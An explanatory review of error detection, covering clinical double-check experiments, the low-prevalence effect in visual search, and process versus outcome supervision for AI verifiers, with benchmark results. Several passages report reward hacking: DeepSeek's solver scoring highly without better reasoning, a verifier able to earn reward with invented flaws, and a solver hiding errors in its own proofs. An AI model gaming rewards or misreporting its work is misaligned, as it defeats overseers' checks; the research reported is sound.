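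The planted errors also favoured the checklist, because Nealon and colleagues used the same risk analysis of the software to choose the errors and to write the list. The experiment therefore shows how well a checklist helps people catch errors that its writers foresaw. Even then, only one of the six trainees with the list noticed a target that did not match the prescription. The paper does not report how often participants flagged the correct plans, so it is unclear whether the list made them better at telling good plans from bad or just more likely to flag any plan.

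A second experiment with the same software tested a change to the material that people read. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues told participants that they were testing how easy the system was to use and did not mention errors, which made the participants less likely to be unusually alert. Four trainee doctors compared ten treatment requests with the original prescriptions and caught 75% of the planted errors. Two of them missed a request that named the wrong lymph nodes. All four said that the form, which ran the choices for several target areas together in a list, was hard to read. After the developers rearranged it, five new trainees caught every error. The groups are tiny, but the new layout, unlike a checklist, adds no work.

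In another part of the study, five radiographers (radiation therapists in American usage) reviewed CT scans. Four caught all three errors and rejected the scans. The fifth also noticed all the errors and said so aloud, but then approved every scan because of a distraction in the room, a failure to act on the errors rather than to detect them.

Physicists did worst, on a step where they approved the outlines of organs and targets before planning. The first physicist found half of the errors. The researchers then discovered a display bug and started again with a single planted error, a target outline with ten slices missing. None of the physicists noticed it. Nealon and colleagues concluded that clinics should not count this step as a check on outlines, and that the oncologist has to review the outlines before approving the final plan.

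People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance. The radiographer who approved all the faulty scans rated their confidence in having done the task correctly as 5 out of 5, and so did a trainee who missed half the errors.

### Do people check a machine's work less carefully?

Two of the five physicists in Court's experiment never looked at the margins. Automation bias could explain this, since they may have assumed that the software had got the margins right. But ordinary habit explains it equally well. Court and colleagues point out that the share who did check is in line with a survey of physicists' usual practice. The instructions also told reviewers to assume that a physician had already reviewed each plan, which could have made them trust the physician instead of the software.

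An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to do the same task with or without a machine's answer, and making some of the answers wrong. Automation bias would appear as a higher error rate among those who saw the wrong answers. The radiotherapy experiments had no such comparison. Nealon's trainees checked automated plans with planted errors, and some were randomly chosen to get a checklist, but all of them saw the software's output.

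Comparing studies gives only a rough indication of automation's effect. Without a checklist, Nealon's physicists caught 68% of the errors in automated plans, and Gopan and colleagues found a rate of 67% for mock charts in an experiment that was not about automation. The errors differed between the studies, so the similar rates don't rule out an effect of automation in either direction. The hazard study's designers had planned to include one error that they linked to automation bias, a target that the software had outlined badly, but they dropped it when they restarted the test.

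### An opioid round with a missing double check

On hospital wards, staff may hardly do the required checks at all. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) set up a mock patient room at Lausanne University Hospital and asked 86 pairs of staff to prepare and give a dose of morphine. The pairs were nurses, healthcare assistants or doctors from the geriatric department, which requires an independent double check for every opioid.

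The researchers planted four errors based on real incidents. The name and date of birth on the patient's wristband differed slightly from those in the record. The patient was prescribed morphine despite an opioid allergy listed in the record. The cupboard held a weaker morphine solution and an injectable one, but not the one prescribed, and the open bottle was past its use-by date. Between 55% and 63% of pairs caught each error. Doctors noticed the allergy more often than nurses and assistants did (75% against 47%), while nurses and assistants noticed the out-of-date bottle more often (69% against 46%). A doctor and a nurse working together might therefore catch more errors than two people from the same profession, but the experiment included no such pairs.

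Once the dose was ready, the observers scored the double check on seven items, such as going back to the original prescription and independently checking the patient's identity. The median pair did one of the seven. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% of pairs did, while 24% checked the patient's identity and 9% checked the route. The pairs knew that the session was a training exercise, and its stated purpose was to practise these checks. If being in an experiment made them more alert, they must do even fewer of these checks in their ordinary work.

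The dose required some arithmetic, and 95% of the pairs of staff drew up the right volume. Many of them seem to have used the double check only to go over that arithmetic again, and not to recheck for the wrong patient or the allergy, which they had missed much more often the first time.

### Why people miss rare errors

Every opioid session contained four errors, half of the plans in the checklist study had one, and a quarter of the plans in Court's experiment did. Errors are usually far rarer at work, and people miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things seldom appear.

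Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30%, even though the tools were no harder to see. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

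A standard model of such decisions, signal detection theory, helps to explain it. Each picture gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a target. The amount varies at random, but on average it is d units higher when there is a target. The viewer answers "present" if the evidence exceeds a threshold t. If the variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, then

share of targets missed = Φ(t − d)

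share of false alarms = 1 − Φ(t),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Take d = 3 for illustration. A threshold of 1.52 gives 7% misses and 6% false alarms, and a threshold of 2.48 gives 30% misses and 0.7% false alarms. A shift of about one unit in the threshold is therefore enough to produce Wolfe's figures, even if people see the targets just as well as before.

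Raising the threshold is reasonable if all wrong answers are equally bad. When one picture in a hundred has a target, a viewer with d = 3 makes the fewest errors with a threshold of about 3, but then misses half the targets. A missed weapon or tumour is much worse than a false alarm.

Later experiments mostly support this account. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before answering "present" (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed (0.13, not significantly different from zero). The 1.80 figure is probably somewhat too high, because smaller studies reported larger increases in the evidence people demanded. The increase was not reliably smaller among professional searchers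 than among novices.

The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues point out that many real jobs provide little immediate feedback, so the effect may be smaller outside laboratory experiments.

People sometimes miss a target because they answer too quickly. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), students who searched displays for tools missed 10% of them when half of the displays had one, and 31% when only 2% did. Other students, who could press a key to correct their previous answer, missed only 10% of the rare tools, because they had often noticed the tool just after pressing "absent". But the students' searches took less than three seconds on average, while a radiologist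 spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses explain missed tumours.

Boredom may also cause people to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. When targets were rare, people reported more mind wandering on the searches that contained one, and people whose minds had wandered missed more targets. In most of the statistical models, knowing how often targets appeared added little once mind wandering was included, but Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has a direct effect. Their result is hard to reconcile with the finding that rarity doesn't impair the ability to see targets, because mind wandering should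 impair that ability, and in their data it was also associated with more false alarms. The experiment didn't control when people's minds wandered, so another factor, such as fatigue, may have caused both the mind wandering and the misses.

People can be more likely to miss a rare kind of error even in a job where errors as a whole are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-search game in which players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a nurse who often corrects wrong volumes may still miss a wrong drug if that error occurs only once a year.

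All of this evidence comes from searching pictures. Reviewing a treatment plan takes much longer and partly involves comparing numbers, so the size of the effect there is unknown. If the effect carries over, the 67% and 68% for physicists are higher than they would be in a normal week, when most plans are correct.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

Many of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several: making people wait before they answer, showing half of the display at a time, and using an eye tracker to show people where they have not looked. Filming the searchers improved detection in general but did not change the gap between rare and common targets. Adding a second reader has had mixed results.

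Lowering people's thresholds for reporting an error reduces misses but increases false alarms. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. False feedback led some participants to believe that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but flagged more healthy images and were no better at telling healthy images from those with cancer. When the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did help with mammograms.

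The most promising method is to plant extra targets in the work itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and his co-workers tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback increased detection. Those bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead scattered the extra targets through the task and told people after each one where it had been. Students searching for a T among Ls then found more of the real targets, with no significant increase in false alarms.

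In a second experiment, the students looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, detection improved only for that kind. A third experiment tracked the students' eyes. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, although the students looked at no more items before giving up. They looked first at items that resembled the most common planted target. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

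Airports in many countries already do something similar. Their scanners project fictitious weapons into images of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards that the weapons were not real. The main purpose is to train and monitor staff, but Becker's results suggest that it may also help them find real weapons that look like the fictitious ones. AAPM's *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review* offers medical physicists mock plans with planted errors to practise on, because a reviewer may check several real plans before meeting a significant problem. But this practice is separate from their daily work, so it may not make errors seem more common there.

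*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted targets into a simulated screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planted targets are most useful where a second person is unaffordable. They have to include rare and awkward kinds of error, since people may get no better at finding the kinds left out.

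## Experiments on training AI systems with feedback on each step

Medical physicists can practise on a few mock plans with planted errors, but an AI verifier needs thousands of labelled examples to learn from. Labelling every step (process supervision) costs more than labelling only the final answer (outcome supervision), because a program can check the final answer against an answer key, while a person usually has to judge each step.

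### How a process reward model scores a solution

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that later teams built on. A language model, here called the solver, writes solutions to mathematical problems with one step per line. People then label each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stop at the first negative one. Neutral steps are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Steps after a mistake are hard to label fairly, since a step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Labelling up to the first mistake also takes little more work than judging whether the whole solution is right, because without an answer key a person has to look for the first mistake anyway.

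A second language model, the process reward model, learns to predict these labels. After each step it gives the probability that the step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score of the whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose a child weighs 18 kg, the dose is 15 mg per kg, and the syrup contains 120 mg per 5 ml. The table shows two solutions with invented probabilities.

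| Step | Correct solution | Probability | Faulty solution | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 × 15 = 270 mg | 0.99 | 18 × 15 = 270 mg | 0.99 |
| 2 | 120 ÷ 5 = 24 mg per ml | 0.97 | 120 ÷ 5 = 20 mg per ml | 0.10 |
| 3 | 270 ÷ 24 = 11.25 ml | 0.96 | 270 ÷ 20 = 13.5 ml | 0.60 |
| 4 | Give 11.25 ml | 0.98 | Give 13.5 ml | 0.70 |
| Score | | 0.90 | | 0.04 |

If the faulty solution were a training example, a person would label step 1 positive and step 2 negative, then stop. An outcome reward model, which learns from final answers, would get only the label "wrong" for the whole solution.

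Multiplying the step probabilities penalises long solutions. If every step has a probability of 0.98, a four-step solution scores 0.92 and a twenty-step one 0.67. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, but this made little difference.

Developers use such a verifier to pick the highest-scoring of many solutions the solver has written to a problem, or use its scores as rewards for training the solver. Picking a solution is an end check, even though the verifier scores every step, because the solution is already complete.

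### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. For outcome supervision, they showed a model five worked examples (a "few-shot" start) and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then trained it on the solutions with the right final answer and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the same model to imitate solutions written by people.

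Each solver then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and was graded on its most common answer. The error rates were nearly the same, at 23.5% with outcome supervision and 22.3% with process supervision. Outcome supervision also required much less labeling, since it needed only the answer to each training problem instead of a full written solution.

The reasoning differed more. For each of several solvers, people looked for wrong steps in solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

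| Solver's training | How it chose among its solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, then final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Few-shot, then final answers | Answer-trained verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Few-shot, then scores from an answer-trained verifier | Answer-trained verifier | 13.8% | 5.5% |
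| Human solutions | Answer-trained verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Answer-trained verifier | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then scores from a step-trained verifier | Step-trained verifier | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues report wrong-reasoning rates of at least 12.4% for few-shot models trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. They write that all models trained directly on final answers reasoned badly, but one such model in their table had a rate of only 3.7%. It had imitated human solutions before it was trained on final answers, so those solutions may matter more than the later rewards.

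The raters often disagreed. The 12.4% is an average of their results. Both raters saw an error in 2.1% of the solutions, and at least one did in 22.8%. For the 3.8%, the figures are 0.5% and 7.1%. The process-based method does better by either measure, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

One of the faulty solutions was to a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got 12, the right answer.

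Wrong steps that still lead to the right answer matter most for checking, because comparing the answer with the key misses them and only checking the reasoning can find them. A pupil who learns from the solution would learn the wrong step too.

Verifiers trained only on final answers judged steps fairly well. Their predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels they were trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. This would explain why wrong reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the few-shot solver learned from such a verifier's scores instead of directly from the answers. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

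The scores can also be used to flag answers that may be wrong. When Uesato and colleagues withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest scores, the error rate fell from 14.1% for all answers to 2.7% for the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, that means withholding 300, of which about 122 are wrong, and letting 19 wrong ones through. As a check on final answers, the verifier therefore has a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 79%. In early experiments, the researchers also tried an in-process check, in which a verifier chose among candidates after each step. The final-answer error was one or two percentage points higher than when choosing among finished solutions.

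### Eight hundred thousand step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more labels. Their solver and verifiers were versions of GPT-4, and the problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier, so each contained at least one error that the verifier had missed. The researchers estimated that choosing solutions at random would have required 2.6 times as many labels to train an equally good verifier.

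For each of 500 test problems, the solver wrote 1,860 solutions. The solution that the step-trained verifier scored highest had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An answer-trained verifier did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the step-trained verifier did clearly better than both. Its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest problems, the answer-trained verifier got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong one that it scores too highly.

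The three methods ranked in the same order on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training. The step-trained verifier picked a right answer for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained verifier and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

The main comparison wasn't entirely fair, since the two verifiers had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Paying people to label everything again would have cost too much, so they used the large step-trained verifier as a substitute. Small verifiers learned from the same solutions with one of three kinds of label:

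- the large verifier's judgement of each step, up to the first error
- its judgement of the whole solution
- a comparison of the final answer with the key

Labels on each step gave the best results for every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Judgements of whole solutions came next, ahead of comparison with the answer key, probably because comparison with the key accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. The experiment separates the effect of locating an error from the effect of judging the whole solution more accurately, but the labels came from a model that makes mistakes.

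The verifier does miss some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random one back. The solver had to find the chance that both bags end up with the same contents. It counted five ways to exchange the same colour, one per colour, and the verifier accepted this step. There are actually ten, because Bob has two balls of that colour by the time he chooses.

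Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Their results show that step labels help a verifier pick solutions with correct answers, but not how often those solutions used wrong reasoning.

### Why the two comparisons differ

Uesato's similar rates of 23.5% and 22.3% came from two ways of training the solver, whereas Lightman kept the solver fixed and trained only verifiers. The closest equivalent in Uesato's experiments compares two verifiers for the solver that had imitated human solutions, with error rates of 14.8% and 14.1%. The step-trained verifier had learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions. It had also started as a copy of the answer-trained verifier, which made the two more alike.

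Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of step feedback. Their smaller experiment suggests that a few step labels work about as well as many answer labels, and that step labels work better when there are many of both. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem that outcome feedback needs more examples than step feedback, but only by a polynomial factor.

The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. If 90% of solutions to a hard problem are wrong, learning that one more is wrong provides 0.15 bits of information. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first error provides another 3.3 bits. On easy problems, where most solutions are right, the label "wrong" is more informative and there are fewer errors to locate.

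### Automatic labels and lucky steps

Few developers can afford 800,000 human labels. Math-Shepherd, a method published in 2024, replaces the labellers with repeated attempts. A model continues the solution from a given step several times, and a program compares each final answer with the key. The label is

value of a step = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations.

If two continuations out of three succeed, the step gets 0.67. Many developers simply count a step as correct if any continuation succeeds.

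Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of tests needed to find the first error in a faulty solution. Their method first tests the midpoint by having a model continue the solution from there several times. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the method searches for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. It then divides that half in the same way. A 64-step solution needs about six tests instead of 64.

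Luo and colleagues collected 1.5 million labels without human labellers and used them to train a verifier. With its scores as weights in a vote among many solutions, Google's Gemini Pro solved 69.4% of a set of MATH problems, up from 51%. Some of that gain may come from the voting, which helps even without a verifier. In Uesato's experiments, voting alone cut one solver's error rate from 41% to 22%.

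Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that these labels estimate the chance of success from a step onward, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the step itself is correct. Suppose the solver mistakenly writes 20 mg per ml in step 2 of the dose calculation, and each continuation has a 10% chance of correcting the mistake and reaching the right answer. With eight continuations, at least one succeeds 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and the wrong step is then labelled "correct". A correct step in a problem so hard that each continuation has only a 10% chance of success is also labelled "correct" 57% of the time, so the labels don't distinguish the two steps.

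Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba compared verifiers trained on different labels. They tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, where a verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The verifier trained on 860,000 automatically labelled solutions scored 40.1 out of 100. One trained on a language model's judgements of the same solutions scored 46.5, and one trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5. On the hardest problems, the verifier trained on automatic labels accepted only 54% of fully correct solutions, while the one trained on human labels accepted 86%. This is what one would expect if the automatic labels had marked many correct but difficult steps as wrong.

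The order reversed when the verifiers picked the best of eight solutions and were scored only on the final answer. The verifier trained on automatic labels scored highest, at 65.9%, and the one trained on human labels scored lowest, at 64.9%, but choosing the most common answer did better than any verifier, at 66.2%. This test doesn't penalize a verifier for accepting wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer, so a good score is weak evidence that the verifier can find errors.

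One remedy is to keep a solution for training only if the automatic labels and a language model's judgement agree on where the first error is. Zhang and colleagues kept about 40% of their data this way. A verifier trained on that 40% found errors much better than one trained on all the automatic labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgements.

### DeepSeek's return to final answers, and then to proofs

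The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And the solver learns to get high scores without reasoning better, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the verifier to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the training.

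DeepSeek instead rewarded right final answers, which a program checked against a key or by running code, and a fixed output format. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the accuracy of R1-Zero, the version trained purely in this way, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, and each solution's reward depended on how it compared with the others:

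advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Leaving the format aside, if 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This number applies to the whole solution, so training also reinforces any wrong steps in a solution that reaches the right answer.

DeepSeek reports its experience without a controlled comparison, and says the failure doesn't prove that the method can't work. It still considers process reward models good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. A solver that doesn't learn from the scores can't adapt to the verifier's weaknesses, although picking from a very large number of solutions can still turn up one that exploits them. Uesato's solvers did learn from a verifier's scores without obvious harm, but they went through only five rounds of training, while R1-Zero went through more than 10,000 updates.

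Final answers are no help with proofs, where the reasoning is the result. Ten months after R1, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, described a DeepSeek model that learned from a verifier after all. This verifier reads a whole proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, so it differs from a process reward model that scores every step. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was

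1 − |its score − the expert's score|.

A verifier could earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score but citing invented problems, just as Uesato's solver could earn full reward for a right answer with wrong reasoning. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and made the first verifier's reward depend on the second's judgment. The average quality of the first verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the second verifier measured this quality, so part of the gain may only show that the first learned to write analyses the second rates highly.

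The solver also learned to judge its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to declare a proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. During the training, about a quarter of its reward depended on assessing its own work accurately, so it earned more reward by admitting an error than by hiding it.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The verifier then analysed each new proof several times, and further runs checked whether the reported problems were real. A proof got a low score if enough analyses with confirmed problems agreed on that score, and full marks if no analysis found a real problem. This procedure replaced human labellers entirely in the last two rounds of training.

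Human experts judged the final results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For each problem in these contests, it started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the proofs until one passed all 64 analyses or it had completed 16 rounds. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64. The experts' verdicts are stronger evidence than those passes, because the same model wrote every analysis and the 64 checks are therefore far from independent. The contests also contain only a few problems.

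### Step feedback without human labels

Papers from 2026 explore cheaper or more reliable sources of step feedback. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* builds on Uesato's finding that verifiers can learn to judge steps from final answers. A small model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the outcome is right. It earns a reward only for the prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, its ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, compared with 56.5 for Zhang's verifier, which was trained on human labels. But the two verifiers started from different models, and Zhang's did not reason in writing before scoring, so the comparison does not show that human labels are inferior. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools, the same training raised accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Steps determine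 the outcome less strictly in these tasks than in mathematics, which may explain the smaller gain.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, plant errors, as the radiotherapy researchers did. They start with a chain of logical steps confirmed by a theorem-proving program, corrupt one step, and recompute the later steps from the false result. For most types of error, the program then confirms that the corrupted step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so the location of the first error is certain. Verifiers trained on these examples got better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems. One model's average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591. The improvement transferred little to mathematics, where the same model's ProcessBench score rose from 4.1 to only 19.2. The errors come from templates, so the method covers only errors that somebody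 foresaw, as with the checklist for treatment plans.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines step labels with answer labels. Its verifier estimates how likely each step is to break sound reasoning or to repair faulty reasoning. This allows for the possibility that a later step corrected an earlier mistake to reach a right answer, instead of treating the answer as evidence that every step was correct.

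### Where each kind of feedback stands

Outcome feedback is still a more dependable reward than step scores for training a solver when a program can check the result. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome feedback as hard to cheat if the check is trustworthy, but uninformative about individual steps. Step scores are more informative, but they come from a model that can be wrong and the solver can learn to exploit. *VeriGate* tries to add step scores without losing the reliability of the outcome check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats learned step scores as a supplement where outcome checks provide too little feedback. For proofs and other work without an answer key, a verifier has to read the reasoning.

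Some steps don't need a learned verifier. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat (2026) splits a task into small operations, each with a contract, which is a written condition that its output must meet. A program can check, for example, that a request to a software tool names a tool that exists, that a list of tasks puts each task after the ones it depends on, or that a quotation appears word for word in the source. If an output violates its contract, the error is caught at that step and doesn't reach later ones. The method leaves the base model's weights unchanged and searches for a good arrangement of operations instead.

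On two benchmarks, one for programming and one for customer-service dialogues, Bhat's system scored an average of 27.8 percentage points higher than models trained with reinforcement learning on a similar budget. Replacing the guided search with random choice lowered the median program's score from 65.6% to 17.5%. This drop shows that the search contributes to the system's performance, but it doesn't show how much the contracts contribute.

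Contracts don't suit work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as a summary. Even where they apply, an output can meet its contract and still be wrong. Bhat notes that if the system misreads the task at the start, no later contract can detect the error, because every later step treats the misreading as fact.

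## Tests of whether AI verifiers find the first wrong step

A verifier can pick good solutions without being able to locate the errors in bad ones, so researchers also test directly whether it can do this. They give it a problem and a solution divided into steps, and it must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. Only the first error counts, as in the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.

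In one test problem, a solver had to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. Its first two steps were correct. It recalled that cosines repeat every 360°, then subtracted 360° to get 208°. In the third step it claimed that any angle has the same cosine as 180° minus that angle, which gets the sign wrong, so it arrived at 28° instead of 152°. A verifier gets credit only for naming the third step.

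The usual score combines two rates. If a is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, then

score = 2ab / (a + b).

This is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which stays close to the lower one. A verifier that flags every solution scores 0, even if it identifies the right step in every faulty solution, because it accepts no correct ones and b is 0. A verifier that accepts every solution also scores 0. Physicist A in the radiotherapy experiment caught all four wrong margins but flagged 14 of the 16 correct ones. A would score 22 out of 100 on this formula, although the plain average of the two rates is 56.

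The second rate is the verifier's specificity, measured over whole solutions instead of individual steps. It is harder to score well on the first rate than on sensitivity, because a verifier that flags a faulty solution at the wrong step gets no credit.

### ProcessBench

The cosine problem comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which collected 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Twelve language models wrote the solutions. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each one, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The test therefore leaves out many of the most debatable cases, and verifiers would probably do worse on unfiltered solutions.

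The experts also found a wrong step in some solutions that reached the right answer: 3.5% of them on the school problems, 18.8% on the MATH competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems. Uesato and colleagues had written that wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers, which fits school arithmetic but not the harder problems.

In 2024, most process reward models did poorly on problems harder than those in MATH, and general language models asked to criticise each step did better. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, includes a more recent comparison, in which OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest, at 87.9. The paper's own small model, described in the last section, came second at 85.2, ahead of GPT-5.4-Instruct at 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus at 79.3. It was trained with the paper's method,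 TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision).

The top score in this comparison belongs to o1-mini, an old model that Zheng and colleagues had already tested in 2024. It may have scored well because it specialises in long reasoning before it answers, which seems to matter a lot for this task. TIPS training raised one model's score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned in writing first, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels straight away.

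### Harder problems without an answer key

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad problems. Most are open-ended, so a program can't mark solutions by comparing final answers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in them. The mathematicians failed a step if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification.

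The table shows how some verifiers did. Its solution counts are calculated from the published averages, which are consistent with a set of 158 faulty and 42 correct solutions.

| Verifier | First errors found (of 158) | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, labelling every step | 107 | 36 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5, naming the first error | 99 | 33 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelling every step | 81 | 34 | 62.8 |
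| Gemini 2.5 Pro, naming the first error | 83 | 22 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, naming the first error | 41 | 34 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, naming the first error | 2 | 41 | 2.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench. A large process reward model had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but scored 37.3 on this test. Weak verifiers failed mainly because they accepted almost every step. Even ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted a step that made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and another that omitted a case it needed to cover.

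Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a verifier inspect each one more closely and so find errors better. GPT-5's results support this, since it found eight more errors when it labelled every step. Gemini found two fewer, and its score rose only because it rejected fewer correct solutions.

GPT-5 was much better at detecting that a solution was faulty than at finding the fault. When it labelled every step, it flagged 148 of the 158 faulty solutions, but it put the first error at the wrong step in 41 of those 148. Its sensitivity was 94% if a flag only has to stop the work. Someone repairing the work would start in the wrong place in more than a quarter of the flagged cases. In the TIPS experiments, one weaker model kept getting better at predicting whether a solution was right, while its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined.

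Giving a verifier more time to reason helped. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 for labelling steps at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by a smaller model from the same family hardly helped. The votes probably share many errors because they come from one model, and Pandit and colleagues add that repeating a rushed judgement of each step doesn't make it less rushed.

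There was also some encouraging evidence for using weaker models to check stronger ones. Each of the three models that wrote the solutions also judged its own, and on most problems it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. But both GPT-5 and Gemini had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's solutions, and all three verifiers caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. As solvers improve, an unchanged verifier is likely to miss more of their errors.

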